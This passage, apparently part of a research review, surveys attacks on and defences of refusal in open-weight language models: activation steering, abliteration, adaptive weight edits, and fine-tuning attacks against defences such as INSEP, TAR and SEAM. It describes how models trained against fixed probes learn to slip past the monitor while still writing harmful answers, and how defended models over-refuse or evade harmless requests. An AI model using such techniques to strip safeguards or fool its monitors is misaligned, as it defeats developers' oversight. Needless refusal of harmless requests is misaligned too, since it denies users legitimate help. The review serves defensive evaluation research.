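A model might also resist steering by detecting that its answer has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards concepts unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it towards the concept of body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

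Such recoveries are rare. The 70-billion-parameter model visibly restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. This measure doesn't count recoveries that a model doesn't announce. The larger model also differs from the others in its training, so its size may not explain the higher rates.

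The model seems to notice that it has gone off topic mainly by reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy, it restarted more often than the steered model, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. An instruction to watch for digressions raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not make those restarts more successful.

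All of this concerned steering that pulled the model off topic. An attacker who suppresses refusal wants an answer that stays on topic, so the text may contain nothing odd for the model to detect. McKenzie and colleagues leave safety-related steering as an open question. They also point out that the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, so stronger resistance could also block a developer's corrections.

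Training a model to detect steering doesn't seem to help it resist either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of additions involving concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Yet all five models tested for resistance became easier to steer towards wrong answers, with the success rate in Gemma 2 9B rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase may be because the trained models stayed coherent under strong steering, while the original models often wrote nonsense, which does not count as the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The training also damaged safety. Even without steering, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 23%.

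### What happens to a developer's monitor

Developers also read the signals that attackers exploit. A common monitor is a linear probe, which computes a score

z = w·h + b

from an activation h and raises an alarm when z is positive. Developers fit w and b to examples of harmful and harmless text. If w is close to the difference in means, a defence that removes this difference will also blind the probe.

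The conflict is only partial, because a monitor only needs a direction that reveals harmful requests, while an attacker needs one that controls refusal. The whitened direction that remained after INSEP revealed harmful requests but did not control refusal.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* and a longer study of the same approach, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), trained models that did not refuse, either because ablation had removed their refusals or because they had never learned to refuse. The training penalised activations that a probe classed as harmful. When the probe stayed fixed during training, the models learned to shift their activations past its threshold while still writing harmful answers.

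Suppose a probe raises an alarm when the first coordinate is greater than 2, with harmful text at 4 and harmless text at 0. Training can lower both values by 3, to 1 and −3. The probe no longer raises an alarm, but the two kinds of text are as far apart as before, and a new probe with a threshold of −1 would separate them. In the experiments, new probes still detected harmful text. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common, and a newly fitted linear probe was about as accurate as one fitted to the original model.

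The models trained with updated probes also withstood abliteration. It changed their harm scores by between −0.03 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of the standard Llama 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.76. But abliteration targets refusal, and these models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, so there was little for it to remove. They otherwise changed the subject, gave unusable answers or produced broken text. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The test doesn't show how the models would fare if someone looked for the signal behind this new behaviour.

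### Private probes and other places to look

A developer might reply that the monitor can be private, or can read a layer or token that the defence does not change. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction, which gives some reason to expect this to work. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of the request.

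The largest relevant test is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They fitted probes to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the same probes to 138 versions fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of these versions, fine-tuning had raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. In those 84, the original probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when applied just before the answer, but at most 3% when applied at the last token of the request.

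Moving the monitor to an earlier token worked well on requests like those in the probe's training data, but less well on unfamiliar ones. Even in the original models, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other collections. The probe just before the answer flagged 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the near-perfect separation on their own data to differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests.

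*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) gives another reason for caution: a probe can look useful while adding little to an ordinary text filter. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B that attackers had fine-tuned on a few examples, a fixed probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 82% to 94% of the time. A baseline that used only the words of the request did so 81% of the time.

None of these experiments tested a private probe on a model hardened against attacks on its activations, and no published study appears to have done so with an attacker trying to evade the probe. The INSEP measurement comes closest, but it covers one layer of a one-billion-parameter model and involves no such attacker. Keeping the probe secret may add little protection, because anyone with the weights can fit their own probe to similar requests and may arrive at nearly the same direction.

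Like any filter, a monitor can't protect a model that an attacker has downloaded. It is useful on the developer's own servers, where users can't change the activations and the developer could run a copy without the defence. Much of the burden of hiding the signal would then fall on other companies that host the published model, and on people with legitimate reasons to adjust it.

Developers can still make some corrections to hardened models, such as the one that reduced over-refusal in Llama 3 with decoys. But most tests of these models measure only whether attacks fail, not whether the developer's own steering still works.

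### Honesty and other behaviours

Almost all of this research tries to protect only refusal. An attacker might also want to make a model deceptive, and ordinary models seem easy to steer that way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found hallucination, deception and power-seeking among the most steerable behaviours it tested, whereas steering often failed on complex formatting rules.

The best evidence on honesty comes from the longer of the two probe studies, which trained Qwen3 14B against probes for dishonesty and then tested whether the model would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. A newly fitted linear probe still detected dishonesty with a score of at least 0.98, almost the same as before training.

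In at least this one case, training made a model more honest and left its developer able to monitor it. But *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports abliteration tests only for the models trained to be harmless, and does not test whether an attacker could remove the added honesty or steer against it. A linear probe could still read the signal easily, so an attacker would have an obvious direction to try.

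## Attackers who adapt to the defended model

Many of the results so far come from testing a new defence against established attacks, often only one. Russinovich cites the criticism that such tests are misleading unless the tester reworks the attack for the defended model. Two studies have done this for several defences each, and their rankings differ sharply. For example, ReFAT is among the better defences against standard removal in one study and does worse than no defence in the other. The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently.

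### How a broken model can score as safe

A model that has stopped working gives no harmful answers. Nonsense, evasion and blanket refusal all get a harm score close to 0 from the classifier that Brugere and colleagues use, which is why their combined score also measures whether the model still works:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

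Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. The formula takes the lowest of the three quality measures, so a model can't make up for producing gibberish by refusing few harmless requests. In the table, harm is the average over five attacks.

| Defence and model | Harm | Lowest quality measure | Share of MMLU kept | Combined score |
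|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.003 | 0.132 (1 − over-refusal) | 0.66 | 0.087 |
| Refusal aliases, Gemma 2 2B | 0.007 | 0.170 (directness) | 0.49 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.621 (coherence) | 0.95 | 0.583 |
| INSEP, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.088 | 0.913 (1 − over-refusal) | 1.00 | 0.833 |
| No defence, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.600 | 0.940 (1 − over-refusal) | 1.00 | 0.376 |

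Latent adversarial training had the lowest harm here, but the model it produced refused more than 86% of harmless requests. Its combined score is therefore only 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, far below the undefended model's. On six of the eight models in the study, some defence had lower harm than INSEP, but each time that defence had also damaged the model.

Evasive answers are especially easy to misread. When asked for a controversial blog headline, a model trained with ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. In a sample of 500 of an ART model's replies to harmful requests, a search for standard refusal phrases found 8 refusals, while a language model acting as judge found 186. Most of the gap came from 163 replies in which the model neither refused nor answered. Brugere and colleagues checked whether the model would comply if the user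 confirmed or repeated the request. It never did, and in 159 cases it repeated its previous reply word for word. The evasions seem to be a fault in a damaged model, and they also block harmless users.

The formula measures harm on the attacked model but quality on the defended model before the attack. If the attack itself makes the model produce nonsense, harm falls and the defence looks more effective than it is. The study limits this problem by choosing attacks that change the model's ordinary predictions as little as possible, but it doesn't measure how well the attacked models write.

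### Average harm and the attacker's best choice

An attacker needs only one method that works, so an average over five attacks can hide a serious weakness. Brugere and colleagues therefore also calculate the score using the highest harm from any single attack instead of the average.

The difference can be very large. Researchers tried 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen 2.5 7B, to see how much each could improve on its published settings. To save time, they judged each setting only on the model's quality and its harm under two attacks, the affine edit and a forced compliant opening. The best version of circuit breakers had harm scores of 0.018 and 0.013 under those two attacks, and 0.011 under automated weight editing. But under ordinary ablation it scored 0.824, slightly more than the undefended model's 0.801.

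Averaged over all five attacks, harm was 0.18 and the combined score was 0.763, the highest of any rival to INSEP. If only the most harmful attack counted, the combined score would be about 0.16. The search had found a model that resisted the attacks it was judged on, but its average barely reflected that the oldest attack still worked.

### Seven defences on eight models

The main comparison in the same study covers seven defences and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. By the researchers' count, no earlier defence against abliteration had faced more than one attack of that family. They trained each defence three times on each model and ran five attacks:

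- ordinary ablation of the difference in means
- the affine edit, which also uses a reference point
- removal of several directions
- automated editing, in which a program tries many changes to the weights and keeps the best
- a forced compliant opening, which changes no weights

The table gives averages over the models. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning, which the researchers included in case its protection carried over.

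| Defence | Combined score, average harm | Combined score, worst attack | Harm after ablation | Harm after automated editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.571 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.436 | 0.506 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.353 | 0.645 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.455 | 0.820 |
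| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.126 | 0.215 |

INSEP had the highest average score on every model. Its score also fell the least when the attacker could choose the best attack, by 7% compared with 58% for latent adversarial training. Each of the other defences did worse than no defence on at least two models, and ReFAT did so on five.

The defences rank very differently depending on the attack. Latent adversarial training had the lowest harm under forced openings (0.003) but came sixth of the seven defences under ablation. Automated editing was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models. INSEP probably withstood it because the automated search builds its edits from the difference in means, which INSEP has made almost useless. INSEP's weakest result, a harm of 0.113, came from the attack that does not depend on that difference.

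INSEP's performance varied by model. Average harm was 0.29 on Mistral 7B and 0.02 on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, but over-refusal on Phi-4 rose from 10% to 22%.

The comparison also favours INSEP in two ways. First, its training requests largely overlap with those the attackers used to estimate directions, though it also held up in the smaller test with unfamiliar requests. Second, it trains on forced openings, and ART is the only rival that also does so. When the researchers added this training to ReFAT on Qwen 2.5 7B, harm from forced openings fell from 0.53 to 0.20. If that attack is left out of the averages, INSEP's lead barely changes (0.789, against 0.540 for second-placed ART), but ART moves slightly ahead on Mistral.

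### Stronger attacks on Llama 3 8B

Muhamed and colleagues tested their decoys and several trained defences on Llama 3 8B against automated editing and an attack that repeatedly estimates which directions to remove. In each new round, the repeated attack measures the difference in means with all previously found directions removed, then removes the new ones it finds as well. The attacker can stop after any of eight rounds.

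The earlier decoy example shows why repeating the measurement and removal helps the attacker. The first removal left harmful requests at (3.4,−1.4) in the later layers, while harmless ones were at the origin. If the attacker measures again, the difference in means is now (3.4,−1.4), and removing that direction puts the harmful requests at the origin too. Two rounds are enough in two dimensions, but in a real model each removal changes what later layers write, so new differences can keep appearing.

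The table shows attack success rates, along with the share of dangerous-sounding but harmless requests that each model answered before any attack.

| Defence | Harmless requests answered | Standard removal | Automated editing | Repeated estimates, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
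| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% | not reported |
| Decoys, one per layer | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% | not reported |
| Decoys, eight per layer | 94.0% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% |

The last column relies on one judge instead of the average of three, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Defences can still be compared fairly within each column. Results on the standard test are a poor guide to how well a defence resists other attacks. All the defences kept the success rate of standard removal below 7%, but automated editing succeeded on 1.3% of requests with RepBend and 85.3% with ReFAT, almost as many as with no defence. Repeated estimates succeeded on more than half the requests against every defence tested that way.

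Standard removal left ReFAT's conversation score at about 2.5 out of 10, so many of the attack's failures probably occurred because the model could no longer write usable text. Automated editing can try weaker changes in different layers, and some of these may suppress refusal without ruining the model, which could explain ReFAT's collapse.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend did best because training spreads refusal over many parameters, which makes it harder to edit out than if it depended on a few neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, since ReFAT and latent adversarial training also adjust many parameters and failed almost completely. RepBend and circuit breakers both move the activations for harmful text, so removing refusal may not be enough to recover a harmful answer. Triplet training, which also moves those activations, kept the success rate of automated editing to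 0% in its basic version and 30% in its adversarial one, although in both cases the chosen edit substantially changed the model's ordinary predictions.

This pattern did not hold in the larger comparison. Under automated editing, harm with circuit breakers was 0.91 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.92 on Qwen3 14B, about the same as with no defence.

Tailoring a defence to one attack can also backfire. Muhamed and colleagues added protections to parts of the model that the automated editing program doesn't change. The attack then succeeded on 58.7% of requests, compared with 22.3% for an otherwise similar version without the added protections.

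### How much damage the attacker will accept

Repeated removal damages the model, and an attacker who wants useful answers will stop before the damage is too great. Muhamed and colleagues capture this by counting only attacks that leave the model above a minimum level of ability:

success at floor τ = highest success rate among attacks with ability ≥ τ

They define the measure but don't report it for these attacks, though it can be calculated from their results for each round. In the table below, ability is the score on a ten-point conversation test, and the floor in the last column is 7.

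| Defence | Ability before attack | Highest success | Ability in that round | Highest success with ability of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.89 | 73% (round 1) | 7.47 | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.73 | 75% (round 3) | 7.11 | 75% |
| RepBend | 7.69 | 58% (round 7) | 6.62 | 43% |
| ReFAT | 7.37 | 60% (round 7) | 3.46 | 0% |
| Decoys, eight per layer | 7.67 | 65% (round 5) | 6.17 | 28% |

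RepBend has a lower worst-case attack success rate than the decoys, but the decoys do better against an attacker who needs the model to stay capable. Each test used only 100 to 159 requests, so the seven-point gap between their worst cases could be due to chance. Against a separately tuned version with eight decoys per layer, the attack succeeded on up to 75% of requests, but by then the model's ability score had fallen to 2.95. When the attacker required a score of at least 7, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests.

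The result is much clearer for circuit breakers, where three rounds of removal brought the success rate to that of the undefended model and lowered ability by only 0.6 points. The 0% for ReFAT is misleading because it covers only repeated removal, which left ability at 4.4 or below in every round. The attacker could switch to automated editing, which succeeded on 85.3% of requests without the large change in ordinary predictions used in the study as a sign of damage.

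The first round is nearly the same attack as the standard test, and its results also cast doubt on some of the low success rates in that test. After the first round, the model's ability had fallen to 5.40 with circuit breakers and 4.00 with RepBend, and the attack succeeded on 0% and 4% of requests respectively. After the second round, ability had recovered to 7.19 and 8.29, and the success rates had risen to 32% and 20%. Some of the apparent protection in the standard test therefore came from damage to the model's ability, which a slightly longer attack undid. With decoys, ability was 7.96 after the first round, so the low success rate at that stage came from refusal.

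All eight rounds take about 15 to 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, so the only real deterrent is damage to the model.

Attackers limited to prompts can also adapt, and the same defences vary in how well they stop them. One attack searches automatically for a string of characters that stops the model refusing. It succeeded on 27.7% of requests with no defence, 0.6% with RepBend and 1.7% with decoys, but 30.6% with ReFAT. When another language model repeatedly rewrote the request, the attack succeeded between 30% and 44% of the time against every defence, compared with 55.1% against the undefended model. An attack that changes the meaning of a request may never need to suppress the refusal signal, so protecting that signal offers limited help.

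### Why the rankings disagree

How well a defence works depends heavily on the original model. Muhamed and colleagues found that standard removal succeeded on 1.1% of requests to Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, but on 77.6% of requests to Qwen3 8B with the same defence. Similarly, Brugere and colleagues found that circuit breakers reduced harm after ablation from 0.452 to 0.100 in Llama 3.2 1B but made almost no difference in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.801 and 0.797). Undefended models vary too. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removal had not become uniformly harder.

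It isn't clear that Qwen's design defeats circuit breakers. With the published settings, the Qwen 2.5 model behaved almost exactly like the undefended one under every attack and on MMLU, which suggests that the training had barely changed it. But at least one of the 100 alternative settings changed the model a lot, as the lopsided result described earlier shows.

The studies also differ in where their defended models came from. For Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues downloaded defended models that other researchers had released, presumably after careful tuning. For other models, they trained the rival defences themselves. Brugere and colleagues trained all their defended models themselves and had to rewrite ReFAT, ART and the alias method from the published descriptions because no code was available. A poor result may therefore be due to a flawed reimplementation of the defence.

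Mistral 7B is the best model for examining this problem, because both groups trained the same three defences on it. The figures below are for attacks that remove the difference in means. The harmless requests sound dangerous, but the two groups used somewhat different sets of them.

| Defence on Mistral 7B | Attack success, Muhamed and colleagues | Harmless requests answered | Harm, Brugere and colleagues | Harmless requests not refused |
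|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 94.0% | 0.720 | 94.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 35.2% | 96.0% | 0.010 | 74.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 4.2% | 63.6% | 0.713 | 93.9% |
| ReFAT | 57.6% | 96.0% | 0.588 | 94.1% |

The two groups agree about ReFAT but reach opposite conclusions about the other defences. For each of these, the version that resisted the attack also refused many more harmless requests. The groups seem to have trained the same methods to different strengths, and so made different trade-offs between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. They may also have used different versions of latent adversarial training, since Muhamed and colleagues cite the original method and Brugere and colleagues used the targeted one. Either way, it is hard to predict how well a particular model will resist attack just from knowing which defence it uses.

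Neither group tuned all the methods equally. Muhamed and colleagues tried far fewer settings for each rival than for the decoys. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to propose settings for the rivals, but none beat the best they already had. In the other study, ART's published learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was too low for the small set of added weights the researchers trained. They found a better rate for two models but used the published one for the other six, where ART may have been undertrained. But better tuning might not have changed which method came first. On Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP scored 0.776 against its worst attack, and no rival reached that score even when averaged over attacks and using the best of its 100 settings.

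The measures also differ. A success rate is the share of requests the model answered, whereas a harm score gives partial credit for partial compliance. So the gap between ReFAT's success rate of 4.4% on Llama 3 8B and its average harm score of 0.643 across eight other models doesn't measure a change in any one quantity.

### Untested attacks

INSEP and the decoys each did well in a comparison run by their own developers, but the two have never been compared directly. Muhamed and colleagues published the decoys after Brugere and colleagues had finished their evaluation, and did not include INSEP in their own. Nobody has reported results for INSEP against repeated estimates, the attack that succeeded on more than half the requests against every defence it was tested on.

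Brugere and colleagues name two other gaps. They did not test an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model for its effect on refusal. INSEP makes the averages of harmful and harmless requests nearly equal, but this search doesn't need them to differ. They also expect someone to develop an attack that edits the model's weights using a non-linear estimate of refusal. No known attack does this, as existing non-linear methods change activations while the model runs. Those methods work for someone running the model on their own computer, but they don't produce an altered copy that others can download.

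Some results suggest that a wider search would find more successful attacks. Removing several directions has beaten a defence that withstood the removal of one. When the attacker could choose among token positions as well as layers, harm reached 0.328 for INSEP in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.538 for ART and 0.776 for circuit breakers.

Research on image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. Developers proposed many defences against images altered to cause mistakes, but tested them mostly against existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set a stricter standard, requiring that the attack be designed after the defence is fully specified and use everything known about it. Developers began to run such tests, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen recently published defences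 whose developers had attempted them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that attacks must be designed for each defence and can't be automated.

By that standard, most of the attacks in the two comparisons are only partly adaptive. They re-estimate directions on each defended model but follow the same procedure whatever the defence. The attempts to find and switch off the decoy neurons, described earlier, came closer because they exploited how the decoys work. But Muhamed and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and an outsider with more to gain from breaking the defence might try harder.

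*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends choosing the best attack separately for each input. Suppose one altered model answers half of the harmful requests and another answers the other half. Each model alone gives the attacker a 50% success rate, but an attacker who keeps both gets an answer to every request. Kuo and colleagues counted success this way when they tested up to 96 altered models. The worst-case rates of 58% for RepBend and 65% for decoys come from a single round of the attack, so an attacker who kept a copy from every round would do at least as well and possibly much better.

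## Attackers who retrain the model

Many of the defences so far try to spoil the attacker's estimate of where refusal lies, but fine-tuning needs no such estimate. The attacker collects harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model to reduce

−log p(harmful answer | harmful request)

Training then changes whichever weights make those answers more likely, including any that produce refusals.

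Spreading the refusal signal across more dimensions need not slow retraining much. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score s = w·h from the activation h, and the attacker trains the weights w to lower it. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to w − ηh, which lowers the score by η‖h‖². The concentrated signal h = (3,0,0) and the spread-out signal h = (√3,√3,√3) both have length 3, so one step lowers the score by 9η in either case.

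Separate directions for different requests help a little more. Suppose three kinds of harmful request have the signals (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3). Training on one kind leaves the other two scores unchanged, and training on an equal mix lowers each score by only 3η per step. But the attacker can compensate by training on the mix for three times as long.

### Removal defences under fine-tuning

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because its results hardly differed between defences. In a trial on Llama 3.2 1B, they fine-tuned the undefended model and seven defended versions for 100 steps, then measured harm on the same 0-to-1 scale.

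| Defence | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after the worst removal attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.004 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model's harmfulness score was within 0.07 of the undefended model's, and four of the seven defended models were more harmful. Even Booster, which its developers designed to resist fine-tuning, gave no protection. Under the worst removal attack, the same eight models' scores spanned a range of 0.83. That range somewhat overstates how well the defences worked, because the model with the lowest score also refused every harmless request. The other six defences scored between 0.049 and 0.701.

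The trial covers one small model and one length of training. A defence that worked for 50 steps and then failed would give the same result here as no defence.

### TAR and SEAM

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer is still training the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measure how unsafe the copy is, and use the gradient of that measure to update the original weights. A second part of the loss preserves the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text. When training aimed only to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they instead reward the attacked copy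 for uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over many words. To protect refusal, they reward it for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. They tested the method against up to 26 attacks and report that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

SEAM (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025, *Self-Destructive Language Models*) trains a model so that retraining it to give harmful answers also damages its general ability. It does this by minimising the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_a for the loss on harmful answers and g_b for the loss on ordinary text. An attacker's step of size η along −g_a changes the loss on ordinary text by about −η(g_a·g_b). If both gradients have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.5, that loss falls by about 0.5η, so the attack improves the model's general ability. If the similarity is −0.8, the loss rises by about 0.8η, so the attack makes the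 model worse at ordinary text. SEAM also trains the model on refusals and raises its initial loss on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more of these damaging steps.

SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four ability tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then built the defence using seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. The strongest attack left the undefended model with a harm score of 77.5% and an ability score of 48.9%. The defended model scored 0.0% for harm and 26.6% for ability, which is close to guessing.

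An attacker could try to avoid the collapse by mixing in ordinary training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, harm reached 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, and both models kept their abilities. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attacks that pursue a particular harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

Kuo and colleagues question an assumption behind both defences, that the attacker has to teach the model something harmful. A pretrained model already contains much of the relevant knowledge, so fine-tuning often just removes the refusals that block access to it. Abliteration can remove these refusals without any training, as it did in their tests on SEAM.

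### A benchmark of retraining attacks

The broadest independent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks retrain the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variants of the attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74.

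Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama 3 8B: ReFAT, circuit breakers, triplet training, latent adversarial training and TAR. Hossain and colleagues downloaded each one from the defence's developers, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain the results. With triplet training, worst-case harm was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered worst-case harm by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. This loss of capability may also explain some of TAR's apparent resistance, since the harm score partly reflects how specific and convincing an answer is.

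Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score to 7–9%, yet average harm after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

The defences looked better against a much weaker attack, with little harmful data and few training steps. Tuning Booster's settings to that attack cut harm on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 under every tested setting of Booster and TAR. The weaker attack is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company can limit the data and the length of training there, but not for someone who has downloaded the weights.

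Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning raised harm to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.93 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, slightly higher than in the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

### When the attacker keeps training

A developer has to settle on a defence before release, whereas the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that existing defences fail because of this asymmetry. They surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found four basic designs:

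- keeping the model safe under small changes to its weights or activations
- stripping useful information from its activations on harmful text
- simulating a short attack and training against the result, as TAR does
- tying progress on harmful answers to a loss of ability, as SEAM does

Each design trains the model to resist a limited attacker, and nothing maintains the protection after release. An attacker who retrains the model for long enough can move its weights outside the region where the protection holds.

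To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three strengths, for 72 runs in total. Each run trained the model for three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, and they tracked harm and ability throughout. In all 72 runs, harm was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. In most runs it rose during the first pass, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Under the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

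A higher score at the end than at release is a low bar, as the smallest increase was only 0.022. Some defences also made the attacker pay in ability. The clearest cases involve VAA, a defence that trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights:

| Model, strongest attack | Harm at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
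| Zephyr 7B with VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

On Zephyr the defence held throughout, but it had already lowered the model's ability score, which was 0.664 without the defence. On Qwen3 the attack destroyed much of the model's ability. Attacks on models with other defences did not have this effect. Retraining Llama 2 with a defence called Vaccine raised its harm score from 0.013 to 0.393 and also improved its ability.

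Each run used a single random seed, and the six defences did not include TAR or SEAM. TAR has failed other outside tests. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which a new random seed or a different learning schedule was enough to overturn TAR's original results. The evidence that SEAM resists fine-tuning still comes mainly from its developers' experiments. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, but they tested SDD, which is also meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. With SDD, harm on two chat models stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level.

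Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only around several hundred training steps at best. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack burdensome.

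### What partial protection is worth

Whether making attackers do extra work is worthwhile depends on who alters models and how the altered models spread. The survey by 10a Labs offers evidence for and against it.

Most people who strip refusals use an easy method, so a defence that blocked it might prevent many alterations, even if a determined attacker could still retrain the model. A single automated removal tool accounted for none of the new uncensored models in October 2025 and 54% in early 2026. The number of people or groups producing such models grew from about 640 to more than 1,055 after the tool's release. Effort also seems to affect who continues, since about 49% of the tool's users published one model and stopped, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

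The argument against these defences is that a determined attacker can share the retrained model. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies in the survey. Most users download a model whose safeguards someone else has already defeated. At least one producer had been fine-tuning refusals away for nearly two years before the automated tool existed, so people already have the skills to do without it.

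The more people attack a model, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds. Suppose a defence stops each attacker 99% of the time, and their attempts are independent. The chance that every attacker fails is about 90% with ten attackers (0.99¹⁰), but about 5% with 300. The same defence could therefore protect a model that few people attack, but would probably only delay the first altered copy of a popular one. It could still reduce the number of altered models available and leave some of them less capable.

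Cost alone is also unlikely to stop real attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would deter attackers.

Partial protection also helps against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the undefended Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.35 after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 for the version with triplet training. Under deliberate attacks, both versions averaged 0.85.

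### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

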